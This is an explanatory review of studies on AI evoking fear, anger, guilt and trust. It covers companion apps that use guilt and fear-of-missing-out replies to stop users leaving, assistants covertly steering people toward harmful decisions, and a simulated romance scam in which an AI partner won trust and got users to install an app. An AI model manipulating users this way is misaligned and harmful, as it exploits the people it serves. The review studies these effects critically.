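In the *Speaking in Feelings* experiment, two people selected ten texts and one image for each emotion before anyone else saw them, so the results describe a language model working with two human editors. Selection may also have affected the finding that images evoked stronger feelings than text. If the editors had about as many candidate images as texts, picking the best image was a stricter filter than picking the ten best texts.

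How much selection helps depends on how much the items differ and how well the selectors can judge them. If the items' effects follow a normal distribution, the average gain from choosing the best of several is:

gain = *k* × *ρ* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the items' true effects, and *ρ* is the correlation between the selector's judgement and those effects. The value of *k* is 1.16 for five candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Suppose a model's messages raise fear by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If a selector with perfect judgement chooses the best of ten, the chosen message would raise fear by 10 + 1.54 × 5 = 17.7 points. If the selector's judgement has a correlation of only 0.5 with the true effects, the increase is about 13.9 points.

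Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, directly tested whether selecting among AI messages increases their effect, though on opinions instead of emotions. Participants read a message in favour of a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, which was either unselected or picked from five by an earlier participant. Unselected messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban and 1.8 for the weapons ban, compared with a neutral message. Selection added an average of 0.94 points across the two issues, with a margin of error from almost zero to 1.88.

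If 0.94 is right, *ρ* × *s* was about 0.8 points, so either the five messages were about equally persuasive or ordinary people couldn't tell which would work best. Selection might help more with fear, since people can notice whether a message scares them, but this study can't show that.

The picture studies differed in how much people helped the AI. Chiu and colleagues rewrote prompts repeatedly, regenerated parts of images and corrected others in Photoshop. In their first round, Gilbert and colleagues filtered the AI pictures for realism and chose the originals partly by how realistic their AI counterparts looked. Behnke and colleagues refined their images with local cultural experts. Xing and colleagues kept every image from every generator, so theirs is the best of these studies for judging what image generators do without an editor, although people still designed the prompts.

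Human selection is reasonable when testing what a propaganda team could do with AI, because such a team would also discard its weak drafts. It is more of a problem when testing a chatbot that talks to thousands of people at once, since nobody can choose each of its replies by hand. Software could choose them, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, but then the test should include that software.

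### Health warnings and social media posts

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) reports the best text experiment on specificity. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 500-word messages about five lesser-known effects of smoking, including blindness and gum disease, three in a "serious and somber" tone and three in a humorous one. The researchers checked the messages for errors but edited them as little as possible. They randomly assigned 480 smokers to read one of the messages or a control text about how tobacco grows. Participants then rated their fear (fearful, afraid, scared) and mirth (happy, cheerful, amused) from 1 to 5.

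| Message | Fear | Mirth |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2.45 | 1.44 |
| Humorous | 2.05 | 1.94 |

The instruction influenced which emotion people felt. The serious messages evoked more fear than the humorous ones, by 0.40 points (about 0.33 standard deviations), and less mirth, by 0.50 points (about 0.47 standard deviations). Mean fear exceeded mean mirth by 1.01 points for the serious messages (2.45 − 1.44) and by 0.11 points for the humorous ones (2.05 − 1.94), a difference of 0.90 points.

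But both kinds of message raised fear above the control. The averages that Chang and colleagues report imply that the control group's fear was about 1.3, so the serious messages raised it by roughly 1.15 points and the humorous ones by 0.75. Most of the increase therefore came from reading about blindness and the other illnesses, whatever the tone. A tester who compared only the serious messages with the control text about tobacco plants would have overestimated the effect of tone, putting it at nearly three times its actual size.

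The evidence on mirth is less clear. Chang and colleagues write that the humorous messages raised it above the control, but their averages imply a control score of about 2.1, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. If that score is right, the jokes made the subject feel less grim but left people no more cheerful than an essay on botany did.

The researchers didn't measure anger, but they asked about perceived threat to freedom, with items such as "The message tried to manipulate me". All the smoking messages scored higher on this than the control, so some readers may have felt annoyed as well as afraid. Telling participants that the author was an AI instead of human experts made no detectable difference to their fear. The messages didn't detectably increase intentions to quit, though the serious ones made people think they were at greater risk. The researchers used simple prompts with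 ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022, so these results are weak evidence of how frightening a current model's messages could be.

Social media posts may affect readers without explicit warning. In *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible*, Zhao, Gu and Gu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano write posts in the style of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Each post's author seemed better off than the reader, worse off, or neither. The researchers edited the posts only slightly, then had 29 young adults each read seven posts of one kind. Those who read posts by people who seemed worse off scored 6.33 on emotions that come from identifying with someone's misfortune, compared with 1.85 for the other participants (*d* = 2.53).

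Only nine people read those posts, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5, though even 1.5 would be very large. The groups also differed in general negative feeling, but that difference was barely significant. People did little editing afterwards, but they contributed a great deal to the model's detailed instructions, which were based on patterns in real posts. The study shows that short AI-written posts can change how people feel, but it didn't compare fear with anger.

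For the experiment in *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote health stories that matched the habits and difficulties of 31 older adults. It wrote them during the session, so nobody could select the best ones. Participants found these stories more relatable and relevant than standard ones. Adding humour didn't by itself increase their empathy for the narrator. The same design would suit a test of fear, though fear is very different from empathy.

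### Little evidence on outrage

Experiments that measure outrage after people read AI-written news or political messages are hard to find. Bai and colleagues asked readers how angry a political message's author seemed. On a 101-point scale, readers rated the author 7 points less angry when AI had written the message than when a person had. These ratings don't measure readers' own anger, and the researchers hadn't asked the AI to outrage anyone.

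In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder ones. This had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived the articles, which suggests that the argument matters more than the vocabulary, at least for whether readers think an article is biased. However, the researchers measured judgements related to trust, so the milder words may have reduced readers' anger without the study detecting it.

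*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI news summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, but fear in only 21%. These figures come from a language model's judgements of the text, not from readers' reports of how they felt.

Gozzi and Fallucchi (2025), in *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, came closer to a suitable experiment. They trained separate versions of an Italian language model to express joy, anger and fear, and planned to have students use them during a comprehension test. They hadn't yet tried the design on students when they published it in November 2025. Their planned questionnaire asked about students' experience of the chatbot, so even the finished experiment might not show whether the angry version made students angry.

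## Anger, guilt and fear in live conversation

A chatbot can respond to what a person has just said, which a picture or a written story can't. Some of the most detailed evidence on how this affects people's feelings comes from studies of AI companions, apps that offer friendship, romance or comfort. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave, and what people feel when a chatbot resists.

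### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that goodbye phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl" appeared in 23.2% of old conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot active since 2008, and in about 12% of those on two newer systems. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to a goodbye, 200 from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting that the companion would suffer, or holding back a piece of news. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5%, and Flourish, a wellness app, in none.

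The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used the tactics. Across all six apps, the figure is 374 of 1,200, or 31%. The abstract also calls the exchanges "real farewells", but only the apps' side of the conversation was real.

These percentages measure how often the companions made emotional appeals. They don't measure whether the appeals caused guilt, because no human users took part in the chats. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates may depend on the characters as well as the apps. The audit also can't show whether anyone designed the companions to try to keep users from leaving or whether they learned to do so in training.

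### Which feelings kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six fixed replies. The control reply wished the person a calm and peaceful day, and the other five came from the audit. One hinted at neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Another played on the fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what they did on average after Jessie's reply.

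| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent | *d* for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Hinting at neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The paper's claim that such messages raise engagement "by up to 14×" compares 3.60 messages with 0.23. The ratio is large mainly because at least three-quarters of the neutral group sent no further messages. The difference in time, 82 seconds, gives a better sense of scale.

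Part of the difference may have little to do with emotion. A neutral goodbye ends a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites an answer. A friendly reply that ended with an ordinary question would have been a better control.

Participants then rated the anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment they had felt right after Jessie's reply, using three statements per emotion, each on a 100-point scale. In a mediation analysis, anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people told Jessie off and left. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on messages, words and time. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement.

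The guilt result shows why it is risky to infer feelings from a message's wording. The analysis linked the extra messages to anger and not to guilt, even though most people would call "Please don't leave, I need you!" a guilt appeal. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The "fear of missing out" reply also seems to have worked partly through curiosity, and the researchers didn't measure fear.

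The needy reply may still have made people feel guilty. That guilt may not have made them stay, or it may have kept some people in the chat and driven others away. De Freitas and colleagues suspected beforehand that one short chat might not create enough of a relationship for guilt to matter. That is plausible, but checking whether the reply caused guilt requires comparing average guilt after the needy and neutral replies.

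Their next experiment, with 1,160 people, made this kind of comparison for curiosity and enjoyment. After a 15-minute chat, curiosity averaged 67.7 among people who got the fear-of-missing-out reply and 52.5 among those who got the neutral one. Enjoyment averaged 56.8 and 57.7, respectively. Results were similar after a five-minute chat. One sentence therefore raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points and hardly changed enjoyment, even though the two were strongly correlated (0.74). This is good evidence that the effect was specific to curiosity, though curiosity is a much less worrying target than fear or outrage.

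But curiosity seems to explain only a small part of why people stayed. In the analysis, it accounted for six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages, while the same reply had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the earlier experiment. Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations from that experiment in which people kept writing. They classed 42.8% as polite and only 14.8% as negative towards the chatbot, and in 75.4% the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

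These experiments tested five particular sentences more than an AI system's ability to evoke emotions. The researchers fixed Jessie's first reply to the goodbye in advance, with one sentence for each tactic, so GPT-4 never had to work out what would make a given person angry. Participants also rated their feelings only after they had stopped chatting, so having stayed in the conversation could have affected their answers.

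The researchers also didn't ask about these feelings before the goodbye. Random assignment still makes it fair to compare the groups' averages. But anger's role in the retorts is less certain, since irritable people may both report more anger and write more retorts.

Participants discussed the study on Reddit, where one wrote that the experience brought back memories of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they broke up.

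De Freitas was still presenting this work in August 2026. An additional finding, reported in the HBS AI Institute's talk announcement *The Prompt* (2026), is that people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity if they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are bad at noticing manipulation that plays on the fear of missing out.

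The original paper only partly supports that. Another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges instead of chatting, and they rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. They seem not to have minded the tactic much, though, since it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app, whereas the needy reply and the one about grabbing the user's arm did.

### When "emotional" describes the decision

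Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reported an experiment with 233 people on financial and "emotional" decisions. "Emotional" describes the problems that participants had to solve, such as how to handle a conflict; the experiment did not test whether AI can evoke emotions. Each of these problems was hypothetical and had one healthy solution and three harmful ones: withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself.

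Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. Some assistants tried to help, while others secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option. In the emotional problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with a manipulative assistant and 12.8% with a helpful one. The financial results showed the same pattern, though the paper's figures for them vary slightly from place to place.

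This is strong evidence that AI can change what people say they would do, but it isn't evidence about what they feel, because someone can pick self-blame as the best answer to an imaginary quarrel without feeling bad.

The researchers also gave one manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics, including guilt trips. It did no better than an assistant that had only the hidden aim (41.5% against 42.3%), although the simpler assistant may have used similar tactics without being told to. In conversations about emotional problems, the assistant with the list used guilt trips in only 5.1% of its replies. Its most common tactic, used in 45.8%, was to make the person feel good. Most participants described even the manipulative assistants as helpful, which suggests that few were upset.

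### Chatbots that calm people down

More experiments have measured felt anger and fear when a chatbot tries to reduce them than when it tries to evoke them. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had 1,208 American workers recall something that had angered them at work and then discuss it with GPT-4o. The chatbot used reappraisal, which means helping someone see an event differently, for example by suggesting that a rude colleague may have problems at home. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger about the incident fell from 5.31 before the chat to 4.10 after it.

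The experiment can't show how much of that drop the chatbot caused, because everyone received reappraisal. Anger might have faded anyway. The chat had at least five rounds, and the researchers delayed each reply by 30 to 50 seconds, so participants had several minutes to cool off. Writing about the incident may have helped too. But the question included an instruction to think about the incident again, which would tend to bring the anger back.

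The comparisons between groups are more informative. Li and Shih told half the groups they were talking to an AI and the other half they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter, who didn't exist. In one group from each half, the chatbot also validated people's feelings by acknowledging them and claiming to share them. The table shows the average change in anger.

| What participants were told | Reappraisal only | Reappraisal and validation |
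|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | −0.92 | −1.18 |
| They were talking to a human | −1.24 | −1.49 |

Validation reduced anger by about another 0.26 points, and believing that Emily Carter was human reduced it by about 0.3. Both effects are small, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The second estimate may be too high, because the researchers dropped 87 people who didn't believe Emily was human, and suspicious people may also be harder to calm. Validation had less effect on negative feelings in general than on anger. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, it made no detectable difference to their score on a short version of the PANAS.

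In July 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots can comfort people better than other people can. The reports were based on five studies with 1,233 participants in total, described in the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). Researchers compared comforting messages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with messages that people had written about the same everyday troubles, such as missing a promotion. The studies didn't include live chats. According to Antipov's Russian news report *Даже ваш лучший друг проигрывает ИИ* (2026), participants imagined themselves in these situations, so their anger or fear was probably milder than it would have been in real life.

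For anger and fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive than the human ones and felt more positive after reading them, for instance calmer or happier. For sadness, the AI and human messages worked equally well. The AI's advantage seems to have come from practical suggestions such as breathing exercises, and *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, says it may be limited to such suggestions.

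Adding or removing validation made no difference in the Manchester studies, but adding it helped in Li and Shih's experiment. One possible reason is that Li and Shih's participants were angry about something that had really happened to them. Another is that the chatbot in that experiment claimed to share their feelings, not just acknowledge them.

*AI as your ally* reports that venting to a chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear compared with writing in a journal. Journaling is a useful control because it also takes time and puts feelings into words. According to PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, the chatbot did no better than the journal for sadness.

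In a follow-up with 279 people, Hu's *Emotional Support through AI* (2026) found similar benefits whether people thought they were venting to an AI or a human. This doesn't contradict the effect of Emily Carter, because a study with about 140 people per group has only about a 45% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Li and Shih found.

Many experiments on comfort don't measure relief. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people rated the support they got in a five-minute chat, but someone can find a listener kind and still be just as angry. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI.

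### Is calming people the same skill as upsetting them?

A chatbot that can reduce someone's anger may also be able to increase it, since both tasks depend on understanding why the person feels as they do. An AI system that can think of an innocent explanation for a colleague's rudeness can presumably think of a hostile one.

But calming people is easier in some ways than upsetting them. Emotions tend to fade on their own, which helps a chatbot that is trying to calm someone. People who discuss their anger with an expert in managing emotions usually want to feel better, or at least have no reason to resist, whereas someone who notices that an AI is trying to frighten them may stop reading, check the claim or get angry at the AI. And if chatbots comfort people mainly by offering practical steps, as the Manchester studies suggest, much of the skill may not transfer to upsetting them, because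 steps such as breathing exercises have no obvious opposite.

Calming someone is also a less specific task than evoking a chosen emotion, because a chatbot that lowers anger, fear and sadness all at once still comforts well. The person who needs comfort has already supplied the emotion and its cause. To frighten someone who is calm, a system has to find something that the person believes and cares about.

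Training may widen the gap. Developers train chatbots to be supportive and to refuse many harmful requests, so a model might do well at comforting people and badly at frightening them simply because it refuses to try.

Annoying people takes very little skill. When Jessie wrote about grabbing the user's arm, about a third of the people who kept writing reacted negatively. The sentence was fixed and wasn't tailored to the user.

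The calming experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change how people feel, but they are weak evidence that an AI could evoke fear or outrage on demand. A direct test would give the same set of models both tasks, with mild target emotions, and check whether the models that are best at one are also best at the other. They may not be, since Google DeepMind found that success at influencing people in one domain didn't predict success in another.

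### Voices and robots

Systems with a voice or a face might evoke stronger feelings than text does, because a voice can tremble or shout and a robot or an animated face can look frightened. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a talking humanoid robot that used GPT-4 could evoke chosen emotions. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with the robot. The researchers gave it a topic, a role such as friend or psychologist, and a target emotion, and told it never to name the emotion. Afterwards, participants reported what they had felt.

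In the first conversation, the target emotion was surprise for seven people, disgust for five, anger for three, sadness and happiness for two each, and fear for one. Afterwards, people most often reported feeling "attention" (five people), followed by sadness and calmness (three each). Only one person reported disgust after any of the 40 conversations, so the robot succeeded with at most one of the five people it was meant to disgust. In the second conversation, the robot was meant to make everyone happy, and 12 of the 20 people reported feeling happy.

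The paper's totals imply that only two people reported happiness after the first conversation, when the target was usually another emotion. The rise to 12 after the second conversation, when the target was happiness, suggests that the instruction mattered. But the happy conversation always came second and covered different topics, and by then people may have got used to the robot. Just before asking participants what they had felt, the researchers also asked which emotion they thought the robot was trying to evoke, which strongly hinted at the expected answer. Dragut and colleagues conclude that such robots can effectively evoke specific emotions. Their results support this better for happiness than for disgust, and one conversation is too little evidence to judge fear.

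The robot also used a camera to read participants' faces. The software detected disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, although most people said they felt happy, calm or attentive. Its readings matched their reports only 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers think people look serious when they concentrate on talking to a machine. The camera readings alone would have greatly overstated the robot's ability to evoke disgust and anger.

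Voices may mislead in a similar way. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), software analysed how people sounded when a human or an AI interviewed them. People sounded less positive with the AI and much less activated, with average arousal scores of 0.36 against 0.52. By these measures, they sounded the same with the AI as in a static interview. They may have felt less, or expressed less because no human was listening. A tester who judges emotion from recordings could therefore underestimate how strongly an AI affects people.

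Other recent studies of voice systems come close to measuring felt emotion but leave important gaps. Listeners in *Sympatheia* (2026) rated how well an assistant's spoken replies suited a user's emotion, not their own feelings. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), people in a virtual reality experiment did rate their own feelings, using the Self-Assessment Manikin. But they had been acting out scripted happy, sad and angry lines, and they gave only one rating after all twelve, so the result mixes the three emotions.

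*Future You* (2025) has a better design for testing whether a voice or a face adds anything. People talked for seven to ten minutes with an AI version of their future selves, through text, a voice or an animated avatar, and a fourth group served as a control. The questions afterwards included a checklist of emotions. But each group had only 23 people, enough for 80% power only if two groups differed by at least 0.83 standard deviations. If a voice evoked moderately stronger feelings than text, an experiment this small would probably not detect the difference.

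## Trust built over days and weeks

A message can frighten someone in a minute, but trust usually grows gradually, as a partner keeps promises and remembers what the other person said. A five-minute chat is so short that it poorly tests whether an AI system can win trust. Gausen argues that influence in general builds up over repeated exposure, and that an AI system could use its rapport with a user to persuade them more effectively.

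Criminals who run romance-baiting scams already spend weeks or months befriending a stranger online before steering them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) examined one such operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% of them worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

### Deserved and undeserved trust

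If people trust an AI system more after a week, they may simply have learned that its advice is good. A tester has to find out whether they trust it more than it merits, which means that the system must sometimes be wrong. Here are invented results for three versions of the same AI:

| Version | People who follow its right advice | People who follow its wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 20% |
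| Friendly | 85% | 35% |
| Shows its sources | 85% | 10% |

People follow the friendly version's advice more often than the plain version's, whether the advice is right or wrong, so some of their trust in it is unearned. They follow the version that shows its sources as often as the friendly one when the advice is right, but much less often when it is wrong. A tester who recorded only responses to correct advice would have given these two versions the same score.

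Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a user would be right 60% of the time on her own, she does best to follow it whenever she can't tell which answers are wrong. She trusts the AI too much if she also follows it when her own judgement or a quick check would serve her better.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) included a task of this kind. In the study, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered earlier chats, another knew participants' answers to a long questionnaire, and a control version knew nothing about them. After the last chat, participants looked for alternative uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that their bonus depended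 partly on giving plausible answers.

On average, people who had used the version with a memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group did, but not detectably more impossible ones. If anything, memory increased deserved trust. But the result for plausible suggestions was exploratory and could be due to chance. Everyone also did the task only once, so the results can't show whether five days of conversation made people less careful.

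Over the five days, participants felt closer to the AI, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice, whichever version they used. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were didn't change. The control version started afresh each day, so it can't have become more competent by learning about participants over time. Participants may have learned how to get better answers from it, or they may have grown fond of it and rated it more generously. The topic also changed from day to day. A group that first used the AI on the fifth day would have helped to separate the effects of familiarity and topic.

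### Questionnaires about trust

Psychologists distinguish trust in people generally from trust in a particular person. In their experiment on romance scams, Gressel and colleagues measured both with short versions of existing scales. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Scale | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Trust Scale | People in general | "Most people can be relied on to keep their promises." |
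| Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, reliableness | Whether a partner keeps their word | The partner would follow through on a promised favour. |
| Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, emotional trust | Whether it is safe to confide in a partner | The partner would never use hurt feelings against me. |
| Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale | Trust online | I felt comfortable sharing personal details with the partner. |
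| Connection During Conversations Scale | Closeness | Talking to the partner helped me feel less lonely. |

The overall trust score is the average of the scales about the partner. This makes the score hard to interpret, because someone can be good company without being trustworthy. A person who felt less lonely after a chat would raise the partner's trust score even if she wouldn't believe anything the partner said about money.

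### The trust game and other behaviour

In the trust game, which economists introduced in the 1990s, people put money at risk. In a simple version, a player receives £10 and can send any part of it to a partner. The researcher triples whatever she sends, and the partner decides how much to give back. If she sends *s* and gets back *r*, the payoffs are:

player = 10 − *s* + *r*

partner = 3*s* − *r*

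Suppose she sends £8, which becomes £24. If the partner returns half, she ends up with £14. If it returns £4, she ends up with £6, less than if she had kept her money. She comes out ahead only if the partner returns more than a third of what it received. The £8 shows how much she trusted the partner, and the partner's behaviour shows whether that trust was deserved, which a questionnaire can't show.

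The amount sent can partly reflect generosity or enjoyment of gambling as well as trust. Researchers can estimate the role of generosity with a version in which the partner can't send anything back, and the role of risk-taking with one in which chance determines the return. If the partner is an AI, researchers must also tell players who gets the money it keeps. Someone who thinks the money goes to the university may play quite differently from someone who thinks it goes to a company.

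Disclosure is another sign of trust, since a secret gives the listener some power over the person who told it. But people's impressions of how much they disclose can differ from what they type. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people who used the version with a memory didn't report more intimate conversations than the control group, but the number of opinions, feelings, experiences and facts in their messages rose faster over the week than in the control group's. This count doesn't measure how sensitive each disclosure is, so a dozen harmless facts add more to it than one dangerous secret.

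A tester can also have the AI ask for something, such as a donation or a download, and record who agrees. This measure comes closest to what a manipulator wants, but people also agree to requests for reasons other than trust, such as politeness, curiosity or sadness.

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for about three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each participant then received an imaginary €10 and decided how much to donate. People reported slightly less trust in pessimistic chatbots than in optimistic ones and felt considerably worse after talking to them, but tended to donate more. The difference in donations was small and only just at the threshold of statistical significance, so the result needs to be replicated.

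Individuals who trusted the chatbot more, however, also donated more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. The two results are compatible because trusting people may give more whichever chatbot they meet, while gloomy talk about wildlife makes people feel that the cause is urgent, even if they like the chatbot less. A tester who saw only the correlation might conclude that a chatbot must gain people's trust to increase donations, which this experiment doesn't support.

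In political persuasion, too, attitudes and behaviour can change separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conditions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were uncorrelated. Stated trust may be an equally poor guide to what people will do for an AI system, so a test should record both stated trust and behaviour.

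### A simulated romance scam

Gressel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an AI can win trust and then use it. They recruited volunteers from one researcher's university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system based mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but participants believed both were human. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from real scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board had approved the deception.

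On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app as a stand-in for the fake investment. Participants then filled in the trust scales before learning that one partner was an AI.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They gave the AI a higher overall trust score than the human (*p* = 0.007), with clear differences in emotional trust and connection. The AI also scored higher on reliableness and trust online, but those differences could be due to chance. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (about 4).

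Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One described the AI as "a very good listener", and another called the conversations "almost addictive". After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to hindsight. Some participants had briefly suspected their AI partner during the week, but nearly all of them had decided it was human.

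Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but their results include no test of it, and whether it would pass one depends on how many people installed both apps. Every participant received both requests, so the evidence for a difference comes from those who agreed to only one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and none installed only the human's. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, so this split would pass the usual 5% threshold. But if one of the four installed only the human's app, the split would be seven to one, which would not pass, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 7% of the time.

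The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each under a different pretext, and the AI had mentioned its app two days earlier. Some participants may have wanted help with work but had no interest in puzzles. The researchers could have ruled this out by using the same two apps and pretexts for both partners and choosing at random which partner recommended which.

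The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail, so the AI's lead over scammers could be smaller or absent. The result also depends more on how pleasant the individual partners were to talk to when fewer people played that role.

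An AI can beat more experienced persuaders at some tasks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with a professional canvassing firm to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI's conversations increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers' did. This makes it more plausible that the scam simulation's result would hold against skilled humans, but people can donate after one conversation without coming to trust the persuader.

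Requiring participants to chat probably made the task easier for both partners. Participants had agreed to talk every day and were paid only if they did, whereas a scammer's target can stop answering after the first message. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which would make a request to install an app seem safer than a stranger's. Ten people withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have enjoyed such conversations more than most people would.

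The same conditions applied to the AI and the human, so they don't obviously favour the AI, but they do mean that 46% isn't an estimate of how many strangers would obey an AI scammer. The trust scores are better evidence than the installations that the AI outdid these particular human partners. Any trust participants felt was largely undeserved, because both partners were working from a scammer's plan.

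### A month with a friendly AI

The largest experiment on how such bonds develop is a UK AI Security Institute trial led by Hannah Kirk. Of its 3,534 participants, 2,028 talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it, as in their calibration study. They had trained the pattern on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one formal. They made five versions of the AI, with settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and assigned about 400 people to each in the month-long trial. At 0 the model behaved as usual. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

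Written instructions would have been less reliable over a month of daily chats, because participants' requests can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that had only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the altered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

People became more attached to the two warm versions than to the two cold ones. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness about the end of the week's chats by 6.0 points out of 100 and their sense that the AI understood them by 10.3. They also raised reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI or acting on its advice, by 2.7 points, and comfort with sharing personal thoughts by 2.5.

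Attachment was strongest at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, and weaker at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version put people off by showing too much emotion or claiming experiences an AI can't have had, much as an almost human robot can seem creepy. The calibration study makes it unlikely that garbled text caused the drop. But the trial didn't test the suggested explanation, and because it used only five settings, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

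### Wanting more and liking less

At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions became 0.17 points less engaging per session and the cold ones 0.19 points more engaging. Sadness at the end of the week's chats rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" rising while "liking" falls, a pattern that researchers also study in addiction.

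The changes were modest. The warm versions lost only about 3 points of engagement over the month. Sadness rose mainly in the final week. Participants rated how sad they were that the week's chats were over, and after the final week the chats were over for good. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the chats ending rather than a bond that had been growing all month.

Individual results varied a lot. Sadness rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, but both rose for 45%. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. For warm versions that discussed emotional topics, compared with cold ones that discussed politics, the figure was one in 11. These classifications count any rise or fall, however slight, so some people will have been placed in a group by chance.

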